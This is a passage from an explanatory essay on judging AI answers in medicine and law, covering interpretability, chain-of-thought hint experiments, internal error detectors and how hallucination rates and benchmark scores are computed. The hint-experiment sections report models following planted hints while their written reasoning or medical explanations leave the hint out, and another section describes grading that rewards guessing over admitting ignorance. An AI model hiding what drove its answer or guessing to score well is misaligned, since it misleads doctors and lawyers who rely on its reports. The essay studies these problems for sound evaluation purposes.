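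Ratti and Zuchowski cite early results from a Swedish trial of 80,033 women, in which AI-supported breast screening found cancers at a similar rate to screening by two human readers, with much less work for the radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published further results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, covering about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. It would be hard to tell a woman whose cancer the system found that doctors should not have used it until someone could explain it. Some writers have called a preference for interpretable but less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box. This matters in practice because an accurate system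 can't help patients if doctors won't use it, but it doesn't show that the doctors' preference is right.

A good track record can justify relying on a single result, as when a doctor acts on a blood test. That justification is much weaker for open-ended questions. A drug trial tests one substance for a stated condition in a defined group of patients, and a mammography system always gets the same kind of image. People can ask a language model anything in any words, so testers have no fixed population of questions to sample.

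Suppose a legal tool is tested on 900 questions about long-settled rules and 100 about recent changes in the law. It might answer 873 of the first group correctly (97%) but only 27 of the second, which gives an overall accuracy of 90%. For a lawyer asking about a recent change, the relevant figure is 27%, and the advertised 90% is misleading.

Ratti and Zuchowski describe two related weaknesses. A model can learn a shortcut, such as a non-medical mark on a scan that happens to go with cancer in the training data, and then do worse on scans without the mark. Its training data can also go out of date, so a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from the symptoms of 2020 may do worse once the virus has mutated. Drugs have similar problems when doctors give them to patients unlike those in the trial, but the aspirin molecule stays the same, while a developer may replace a language model several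 times a year.

One solution is to approve a system only for tasks it has been tested on, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. That could work for a tool that checks prescriptions for interactions, but it would remove most of what makes a general chatbot attractive. Without such limits, a good test record is a reason to trust an answer only to the extent that the question resembles the test questions. Users can sometimes judge the resemblance without knowing how the model reasons, for instance if they know that the law has changed since the test.

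#### Do known reasons justify an answer?

Knowing the reasons for a medical recommendation isn't enough if the reasons are wrong. For much of the twentieth century, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the breast, the chest muscles and the nearby lymph nodes, because they believed that taking more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. The reasoning was easy to follow, but trials eventually showed that less drastic operations gave patients the same chance of survival.

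Reasons matter more in law, because a legal answer is right because of the authorities that support it. But a lawyer can assess a written argument whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer. Lawyers therefore need the argument to be good more than they need it to be a faithful account of the model's reasoning.

Holm's best case for explanations concerns decisions that doctor and patient make together. An opaque system recommends removing both of a patient's breasts, and the doctor can't say why it ranks this above the alternatives. Holm argues that proven accuracy may be enough for other decisions but not for this one, because the patient has to weigh the recommendation against her own values. Holm seems right about what the patient needs, but she may not need the model's own reasons to get it, since evidence from clinical trials comparing the operations might serve her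 better.

Faithful reasons are probably most useful for deciding when to reject an answer. A doctor who learned that a cancer score depended on a mark in the corner of the scan would know to ignore the score, however good the system's record. A plausible but false explanation based on the shape of the tumour would hide the problem.

### Models built to be followed

Rudin proposes building models that people can follow directly instead of explaining black boxes. A perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box, so the black box would be unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

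Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data. The three-rule model for predicting arrests is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs, the chance of at least one error in 130 is $1-0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may use a black box for decisions that deeply affect lives without proving that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

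Rudin's evidence comes mainly from data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. No three-rule model can answer a question about shipping law. Rudin's proposed rule would therefore do little to restrict the use of language models for open-ended questions, though it might stop a hospital from using one to calculate a risk score.

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) describes a system of language models that comes closer to Rudin's ideal. One model selects statements from a supplied text by number, so it can't add statements of its own. Another receives only the selected statements, not the question, and draws a conclusion from them. The system adds this conclusion to the text and repeats the process until a third model determines that it can answer the question from the latest conclusion. If that never happens, the system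 returns "Unknown". The answer must therefore be derived through the written steps, each of which a reader can check.

The system got 88.1% of answers right on a set of logic puzzles and 78.1% on school science questions. It can still draw a bad inference from good statements, and someone must first give it a text containing all the information it needs. If that text included *Casey* but not *Dobbs*, the system could reason correctly from it and still arrive at the wrong legal test. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that a claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should not be accepted until it has been tested. Researchers had made this claim about attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs different parts of a text, but later work cast doubt on whether those weights explained the models' outputs.

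*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of a black box and help clinicians justify their decisions. Holm compares these explanations to the ideal gas law, which explains how gases behave although no real gas obeys it exactly. But physicists know from experiments when the gas law is accurate, and explanations of language models need similar tests.

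### Hint experiments

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, known as a chain of thought, looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether it is one by slipping a cue into the question. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects:

1. **Baseline.** The model answers a question with no hint.
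2. **Hint.** The model gets the same question with a hint towards a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. **Influence.** Young counts the hint as influential only if the model changes its answer to C.
4. **Mention.** Another language model reads the reasoning in those cases and judges whether it shows reliance on the hint.

The result is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning discloses the hint. A baseline of answers given without the hint is essential, because a model may give the hinted answer anyway. In an experiment with a small model, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that 95 of 100 answers matched the hint, but 37 of those had already matched it before the model saw it.

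Reading a model's reasoning can't replace the baseline. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) includes the instructions given to a judge in a hint experiment on clinical questions. The judge must not count the hint as an influence if the reasoning works through the clinical evidence to the hinted option without referring to the hint. This rule gives the right result when the model did reach its answer from the evidence, but the reasoning could look exactly the same if the hint had determined the answer.

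Early tests of whether models' explanations reflect how they reach their answers were discouraging. As Young recounts, Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models changed their responses when given a suggested answer, but did not mention the suggestion in their explanations. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that how much the final answer depended on the reasoning varied greatly by task. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

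Young's figures are higher. Across 10,276 answers influenced by a hint, the reasoning disclosed the hint 69.7% of the time. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, but this doesn't show that it had improved, because Young's hints were more explicit than those in the 2025 study and the judge used a broader definition of disclosure.

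The choice of judge makes a large difference even on the same answers. Young's main judge was Claude Sonnet 4. The alternative was a keyword search, and if the search found nothing, three other models voted.

| Hint | Disclosed, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, according to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
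| Hidden data contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion is the most disclosed hint according to the keyword search and one of the least disclosed according to the other judge. This is probably because the reasoning nearly always contained the word "professor" but often didn't show that the professor's opinion had affected the answer.

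Users often see only the final answer, so a doctor may not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

#### Results on medical questions

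*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which now have successors, on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the prompt included a wrong hint such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT chose the hinted option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%, and accuracy fell to between 15% and 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

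A model may reasonably treat such a line as information from the user, so following it isn't very surprising. It is more worrying that ChatGPT and Gemini gave medical explanations for answers that the hint had evidently decided. Afolabi and colleagues examined the explanations the models returned, and Young's results suggest that any hidden reasoning might have mentioned the hint more often. Claude was more open about the hint but was still influenced by it. Its openness would have alerted an attentive reader about half the time.

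Afolabi and colleagues also asked the models to support each reasoning step with a quotation from the question. They then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they interpret as a sign that the answer often doesn't depend on the stated steps. This is weak evidence, because medical exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in the white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. A good doctor who used all four clues would still make the diagnosis with one of them missing.

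They also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones. The comparison for ChatGPT is based on only eight wrong answers, and the difference for the other two models could easily be due to chance.

#### What written reasoning is good for

Written reasoning is more informative when the model can't reach the answer without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested eleven models with simple and complex hints. A simple hint states the answer, so the model can use it without writing any reasoning. A complex hint gives the answer only after a calculation, and a judge checks the reasoning for those steps. As the title indicates, the reasoning remains useful for monitoring when the model needs it to use the hint. By the same logic, an analyst should learn more from the written steps of a long valuation than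 from a paragraph explaining why the time limit in Ohio is six years, because a model can recall that limit in one step.

Hint experiments can show that an explanation leaves out something that mattered, but not whether the rest of it is accurate or how often reasoning is unfaithful when nobody has planted a hint. Professionals regularly supply real hints. A doctor may write "I think this is pneumonia", and a lawyer may mention that the other side says the limit is eight years. If the model's answer agrees, its explanation may not reveal that it was following the hint. An easy check is to ask the question again in a new conversation without the hint.

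### Detectors inside the model

Another approach ignores what the model writes and looks at its internal activity. As a model processes text, each of its neurons produces a number, called its activation. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate program, to predict from these numbers whether an answer is wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, followed a method published by Gao and colleagues in 2025:

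1. **Label.** The model answers up to 1,000 questions in one field, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. **Record.** For each question, the researchers record a value $f_j$ for every neuron $j$ in certain layers. This is the neuron's activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing connections.
3. **Train.** They fit a weight $w_j$ for each neuron so that the following formula predicts the errors:

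$$P(\text{wrong})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j f_j)}}$$

4. **Select.** Training penalises the total size of the weights, which drives most of them to exactly zero. The few neurons that keep a weight are the "hallucination neurons".

Gao and colleagues found that fewer than 0.1% of these neurons were enough to predict errors on general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi tested whether neurons found in one field also predict errors in another. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-3B, Nemotron-Mini-4B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and six fields, including law and finance but not medicine.

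They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The table shows averages over the five models.

| Trained on | General knowledge | Law | Finance | Science | Morality | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
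| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morality | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 across fields. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and its maker sets the detector to flag a fifth of the right ones. If the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.783 means it would catch about 60 of the wrong answers, and 0.563 means about 27. Flagging answers at random would catch 20. A detector trained on trivia would therefore be of little use to a law firm.

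Law and science were a partial exception, with scores of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both fields need structured logical reasoning, and that errors in different fields otherwise involve different neurons.

A more mundane explanation may be that the benchmarks are very different tasks. The study counts any wrong answer as a "hallucination", but the legal task is to identify the holding of a case, while the financial one is to classify a sentence from the news as positive, negative or neutral. If a model makes most of its financial mistakes when it answers "neutral", a detector could do well in finance by recognising that answer, which would not help it in law. The selected neurons also changed when the researchers retrained a detector on the same field with a different random seed. On average, only 47% of the neurons chosen in either of two runs appeared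 in both. Under either explanation, a detector needs testing in the field where people will use it.

The neurons didn't seem to cause the errors. When Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the selected neurons in three of the models, the error rate within the field changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Tripling the neurons' activity made no significant difference either. The researchers conclude that the neurons are markers of errors whose causes are spread more widely through the model.

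A detector like this can therefore warn that an answer may be wrong but cannot explain why. If it flags "six years", the lawyer knows to check the Ohio code, but not whether the model used an old statute, confused two kinds of contract or was right. The lack of a flag is not a good reason to trust an answer either, since even the better detector in the example misses 40 of the 100 wrong answers.

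Some newer tools translate a model's internal states into sentences, which look more like reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a sentence explains something only if a test could prove it wrong. It cites earlier work in which some methods gave the same explanation after researchers randomised the model's parameters, so those methods can't have been explaining the model. A proper explanation should predict what the model will do when someone changes the supposed cause.

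Users can apply a crude version of this test to an ordinary answer. Suppose a model recommends the reduced dose of apixaban for a patient with normal kidney function, citing the patient's age (82) and weight (58 kg). If the doctor changes the weight to 75 kg and asks again, the patient no longer meets two of the label's three conditions, so the model should recommend the full dose. If it still recommends the reduced dose, its explanation was wrong about how the weight affected the answer. A switch to the full dose means the explanation has passed one test, and the doctor could try changing the age next.

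## What a hallucination rate counts

Someone choosing a tool for a hospital or law firm needs to know how often it goes wrong, and usually looks for a published hallucination rate. This rate is the number of hallucinations divided by the number of items the testers examined. Those items can be answers, claims or citations, so a rate of 5% could mean that 5% of any one of these were wrong.

### Answers, claims and citations

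Suppose a legal research tool writes ten memos, each with 30 atomic claims and 10 citations. Across all ten, six claims are false and five citations lead to cases that don't support the text, and all these errors fall in the same three memos. The tool hallucinated in 2% of its claims (6 of 300), 5% of its citations (5 of 100) and 30% of its answers (3 of 10), and its vendor will probably advertise the 2% figure.

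A claim rate doesn't determine an answer rate. If each claim has a chance $e$ of being false, independently of the others, then an answer with $m$ claims contains at least one false claim with probability

$$1-(1-e)^m$$

For a 2% error rate and 30 claims, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is $1-0.98^{30}$, or about 45%. This makes the strong assumption that errors are independent. If the false claims all came in answers that were entirely wrong, only 2% of answers would contain one. If no answer had more than one false claim, 60% would.

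Counting answers also favours tools that write briefly. With the same 2% error rate per claim and independent errors, an answer with five claims goes wrong only about 10% of the time. If claims are counted instead, a tool could halve its rate without correcting any errors by padding every memo with 30 safe statements, such as that the Supreme Court is the highest federal court. Counting citations leaves out every claim without one, so a tool could improve its rate by citing only the easy points.

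Even a hallucination rate "per claim" is ambiguous. Suppose one answer makes two claims, one of them false, and another makes 48, all true. Pooling the claims gives one false claim in 50, or 2%. Averaging the two answers' rates, 50% and 0%, gives 25%.

The unit also makes a large difference in real data. In the study of CORA, the dermatology assistant, the share of individual passages without support was about twice the share of whole answers without support. A doctor about to act on an answer should want the rate per answer. The rate per claim is more useful to an editor who will check every sentence and wants to know how many corrections to expect.

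### Frequency and density

Hallucinations are even harder to count when the system is an agent, a model that plans its work, calls search tools and reads the results over many steps. In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 agents on 3,414 tasks in Chinese law. They listed 27 kinds of mistake: 19 concern the law, such as inventing a statute or getting a deadline wrong, and 8 concern how the agent works, such as misreading what a tool returned. A language model then checked each run for each kind of mistake.

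Let $h_{r,s}$ be 1 if run $r$ contains a mistake of kind $s$ and 0 if it doesn't, let $K_r$ be the number of kinds that could apply to that run, and let $N$ be the number of runs. Zhou and colleagues define two measures, which come to

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\mathbb{I}\Big(\sum_s h_{r,s}\ge 1\Big)\qquad\text{density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{\sum_s h_{r,s}}{K_r}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Frequency is the share of runs with at least one mistake, and density is the average share of the possible kinds of mistake that a run contains. Density is calculated separately for legal mistakes and for mistakes in working method. A run with five of twenty possible kinds has a density of 0.25, but it counts the same towards frequency as a run with one.

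| System | Frequency | Density, legal mistakes | Density, working mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the ReAct framework | 89.0% | 27.9% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with the LawThinker framework | 98.7% | 35.5% | 47.0% |

These systems had the lowest and highest frequencies of the 18. Their densities show that the worse system made nearly twice as many kinds of working mistake, but a buyer who looked only at frequency might conclude that all the systems were about equally bad. Density counts kinds of mistake rather than individual mistakes, however, so an agent that invents ten statutes gets the same score as one that invents a single statute.

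The 89% is a rate per run, counting each run as a whole, including reasoning and searches that a user may never see. It therefore isn't comparable with a rate per answer for a legal research product. On questions with a definite answer, an average of 68% of runs that reached the right final answer still contained at least one legal mistake along the way.

The study also gives a reason to doubt the assumption behind the 45% figure that errors are independent. Mistakes about deadlines and mistakes about routes of appeal occurred in the same run 2.82 times as often as expected by chance. Some of this clustering may occur because hard tasks tend to produce many kinds of error at once. Whatever the cause, if false claims cluster like this and 2% of claims are false, fewer than 45% of long answers will contain an error, and those that do will tend to contain several.

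### What the denominator leaves out

Testers have to decide how to treat questions that a model declines to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, made a decision about this in *AA-Omniscience* that now affects many published figures. Their test had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in six areas, including law, health and business. Models had no search or other tools and were told to answer only if confident. The questions include no citations, so a "hallucination" here means an incorrect answer.

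Another model grades the answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it isn't precise enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. Saying that one would have to look it up counts as an abstention. Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct and incorrect answers and of abstentions. Then

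$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}\qquad\qquad\text{index}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The first denominator excludes correct answers. The rate therefore measures how often a model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partial answer, when it failed to give the right one. Many readers will take "hallucination rate" to mean the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

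In the 2025 paper, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a lower hallucination rate than Grok 4 (26% against 64%), but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong. Haiku answered 16% of the questions correctly. Its hallucination rate applies to the other 84%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. Leaving partial answers aside, it answered 38% of the questions, and 58% of those answers were wrong. Grok 4 answered 39% of the questions correctly and, by the same calculation, 39% wrongly, so it answered 78% of the questions and 50% of its answers were wrong.

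| Wrong answers as a share of | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22% | 39% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 26% | 64% |
| Answers given | 58% | 50% |

Haiku looks much safer by the first two measures and worse by the third. Counting partial answers doesn't change this. Jackson and colleagues report that one model attempted only 42% of the questions and every other model at least 65%, so the 42% was almost certainly Haiku's. That would make 52% of Haiku's answers wrong, while counting partial answers could only bring Grok 4's figure below 50%.

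A lawyer reading an answer wants to know the chance that it is wrong, which the bottom row measures. The middle row suits someone building a system that sends a question to a search engine whenever the model says it doesn't know. In that system, Haiku would send many questions to the search engine, including most of those it couldn't answer. Both rows depend on how hard the questions are. Haiku's 58% comes from a test designed to be difficult, and the figure would be far lower on the questions most people ask.

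The index combines knowledge and caution by giving one point for a correct answer and taking one away for an incorrect one. Haiku scored about −6 and Grok 4 about zero. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. According to the paper, a model that declined every question would have scored exactly zero and come fourth.

#### Current models

Scores have risen a lot since then. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, and its index is now called the "net score" (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, leads with 79% correct and a net score of 67.

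The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). But only about 13% of the answers it gave were wrong, because it gave so many right ones. A headline saying that the best model hallucinates 57% of the time would be accurate but would badly mislead most readers.

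This denominator also means that a model's hallucination rate can rise when it makes no new mistakes. Suppose a new version of Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the nine questions in every hundred that the old one had declined or answered only partially, and nothing else changed. It would get 88% right and still get 12% wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%. Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, so these two measures would add 8.8 points to the improved model's score, compared with 10.0 for the old one.

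Conversely, a model with little knowledge can have a very low rate if it declines to answer the questions it would get wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the current list, at 4%, and Gemini 4 Argon rounds to the same figure. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has fewer than two billion parameters, is third at 8%. On an earlier version of the list from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B came first with 1%, but that rate alone is not a reason for a hospital to choose it over Fable 5.2.

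Changes in the rate between models need the same care. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of given answers that were wrong rose only from about 25% to 26%. Fable 5.1 attempted more questions and got some of the additional ones right.

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a much more substantial improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was 4 points higher. The higher accuracy left the newer model fewer questions to get wrong, so its share of wrong answers fell by nearly half on any of these denominators.

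### Penalties for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models keep hallucinating partly because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60. If it guesses, it gets about ten more right and scores about 70. Developers who choose between versions of a model by such scores will tend to keep the version that guesses.

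Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. With a penalty of one point, the guesser gains ten points, loses thirty and ends up with 40, well behind the honest model's 60. More generally, suppose a model has a probability $q$ of being right and loses $k$ points if it is wrong. Answering is better than abstaining when

$$q-k(1-q)>0,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

A tester who wants answers only above some confidence $t$ should therefore set the penalty at $k=t/(1-t)$.

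| Confidence required | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 point |
| 75% | 3 points |
| 90% | 9 points |
| 95% | 19 points |

With AA-Omniscience's penalty of 1, a model gains by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. This may be fair for a quiz, but 51% confidence is too low for a pharmacist giving out doses. If 95% is the right standard for a dose, each wrong answer should cancel 19 right ones. Fable 5.2, with 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per hundred questions, would then score 79 − 19 × 12 = −149, far below the 0 for a model that never answered. However, it answered under a milder penalty and might have declined more questions if the harsher penalty had been in its instructions. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 4% would give it a positive score even with a penalty of 19, provided it answered more than about 43% of the questions correctly.

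Kalai and colleagues therefore want the instructions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that testers can see whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty increases. An instruction to answer only when "confident" doesn't specify how confident the model must be.

Other scoring rules discourage guessing less than they seem to. Google's SimpleQA Verified is a test of short factual questions. As Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains, Google's score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of attempted questions that it got right. With $c$ correct answers and $n$ attempts on $N$ questions, this simplifies to

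$$F=\frac{2c}{N+n}$$

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, $2q$ to the numerator, so a guess raises the score whenever $q$ exceeds $F/2$. A model that scores 0.7 gains from any guess with more than a 35% chance of being right, and the threshold never exceeds 50%, even for a nearly perfect model. Epoch AI, a research group, runs the same test but asks for the model's "single best guess" and reports the plain share of correct answers. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether the model would have admitted ignorance.

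Penalties work as intended only if the model can judge how likely it is to be right. A model that is right 80% of the time when it claims 95% confidence would keep answering under a penalty of 19 points per wrong answer, and would lose an average of three points per question. The scheme therefore tests calibration as well as knowledge. This seems useful for professional purposes, though it could be seen as a fault, because a doctor relying on that model would also be misled by its overconfidence.

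A more serious objection is that no single penalty suits a whole test. AA-Omniscience deducts the same one point for a wrong treaty date as for a wrong dose of a blood thinner. Testers could avoid choosing a penalty by publishing the four counts $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ for each field, so readers could apply one that fits their work.

### Which questions the testers ask

The same tool can have very different hallucination rates on different sets of questions. Testers can broadly use three kinds: questions like those users ordinarily ask, hard questions about obscure facts, and trick questions with a false premise, such as a request for the opinions of the fictional Judge Wilgarten. Here are two made-up tests of one tool, each with 200 questions.

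| Kind of question | Tool's hallucination rate per answer | Number in test A | Number in test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 5% | 160 | 60 |
| Obscure facts | 20% | 20 | 40 |
| False premise | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| **Overall rate** | | **11%** | **30.5%** |

If the testers publish the hallucination rate for each kind of question, a law firm can weight the rates to match its own work. Choosing the weights is hard, because few people outside the companies that run these tools know what users ask. Traps are especially hard to weight, because there is no obvious way to estimate how often real questions contain a false premise.

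Testers often pick hard questions on purpose, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. Jackson and colleagues had an automated system write questions from authoritative publications, then tried each question on models from several companies to make sure the set was difficult enough. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis dropped questions that had become too easy. Most models' scores fell as a result, and Artificial Analysis warns that this doesn't mean the models have got worse.

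For questions with definite answers, Zhou and colleagues went further, giving each one four times to each of six models and keeping it only if all 24 attempts failed. A lawyer can't conclude from the resulting 89% rate that an agent will go wrong on nine out of ten everyday tasks. The filter can also distort comparisons between models, because questions that certain models failed will be hardest for those models and their close relatives. None of the six was in the final ranking, though several came from the same families as ranked systems.

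Developers may train on published questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private, and it removed the 600 it had published from the first version. When it launched version 1.1 in October 2026, it compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points. This is good evidence that the two sets were equally hard at the start, so if a model later did much better on the public questions, there would be reason to suspect that its developer had trained on them.

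Testers can also choose questions or definitions after seeing the answers. A company could test its tool on all three kinds of question and publish only the result for ordinary use, or calculate all three shares in the Haiku table and publish only the lowest. To guard against this, researchers can preregister a test by filing a dated public record of their questions, their definition of a hallucination and their planned analysis before they run it, as Magesh and colleagues did for their study of legal research tools. Preregistration stops testers from adjusting the test to suit a result, but it doesn't make the questions representative, since someone can preregister a test made up entirely of traps.

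### Sampling error

A test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask. Magesh and colleagues put 202 queries to Lexis+ AI and found hallucinations in about 17% of the answers. If the queries were a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error for a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ answers would be

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.17\times 0.83}{202}}\approx \pm 0.052$$

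If a tool hallucinated on 17% of 202 questions, its true rate on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 22%. If a second tool scored 23% on a different 202 questions, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 8 points, so the 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. Giving both tools the same questions usually allows a more precise comparison, because neither tool can get an easier set.

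Jackson and colleagues repeated their test ten times on some models, and the index barely moved, so randomness in the models' answers had little effect. The repeats used the same questions, so they don't measure the error that comes from the choice of questions. A different set of 6,000 questions could still have shifted Claude 4.1 Opus's score of 4.8 by about 2 points either way.

Rates based on fewer questions have larger margins of error. Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of about 57% is calculated from only the roughly 630 questions out of 3,000 that it didn't answer correctly, so sampling alone makes it uncertain by about 4 points. The test's 42 topics average only 71 questions each. If a model answers 12% of the questions on a topic wrongly, the margin of error for that figure is nearly 8 points.

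Counting claims instead of answers can make a small test look large. If 202 answers contain 30 claims each, the test covers 6,060 claims, and a 2% claim error rate appears accurate to within 0.35 percentage points. But claims in the same answer share retrieved documents and misunderstandings. Even a correlation of 0.1 between errors in the same answer increases the margin of error by a factor of $\sqrt{1+29\times 0.1}$, or about 2.

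A perfect score doesn't prove that a tool is perfect either. If a tool's true hallucination rate is $p$, the chance that it answers 100 independent questions without a hallucination is $(1-p)^{100}$. This is still 5% when $p$ is about 3%, so a perfect score on 100 questions can't rule out a rate of 3%. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible rate after a perfect score is 3 divided by the number of questions. A hospital that wanted to be reasonably sure of fewer than one hallucination in a hundred answers would need about 300 answers in a row without one, on questions like those its own doctors ask.

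## How reliable the checkers are

To find which of those 300 answers contain a hallucination, testers would have to look up 9,000 claims, at 30 per answer, so they usually use a verifier, a program that judges whether evidence supports a claim. Most verifiers are language models, and they make mistakes, so a published hallucination rate can be wrong even if the testers chose their questions and denominator well.

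### Checking claim by claim

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people and checked them against Wikipedia. They needed a unit smaller than the sentence, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Many later checkers follow the same procedure:

1. Split the answer into atomic claims.
2. Retrieve evidence about each claim from a trusted source.
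3. Have a verifier judge whether the evidence supports the claim.
4. Average the verdicts.

For an answer $y$ with a set of atomic claims $A_y$ and a trusted source $C$, the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[a\text{ is supported by }C]$$

A system's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the questions it answers, so refusals don't lower it. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. People judged the claims at first, which cost about $4 per biography. Min and colleagues then built an automatic version in which a language model judged each claim against passages from Wikipedia.

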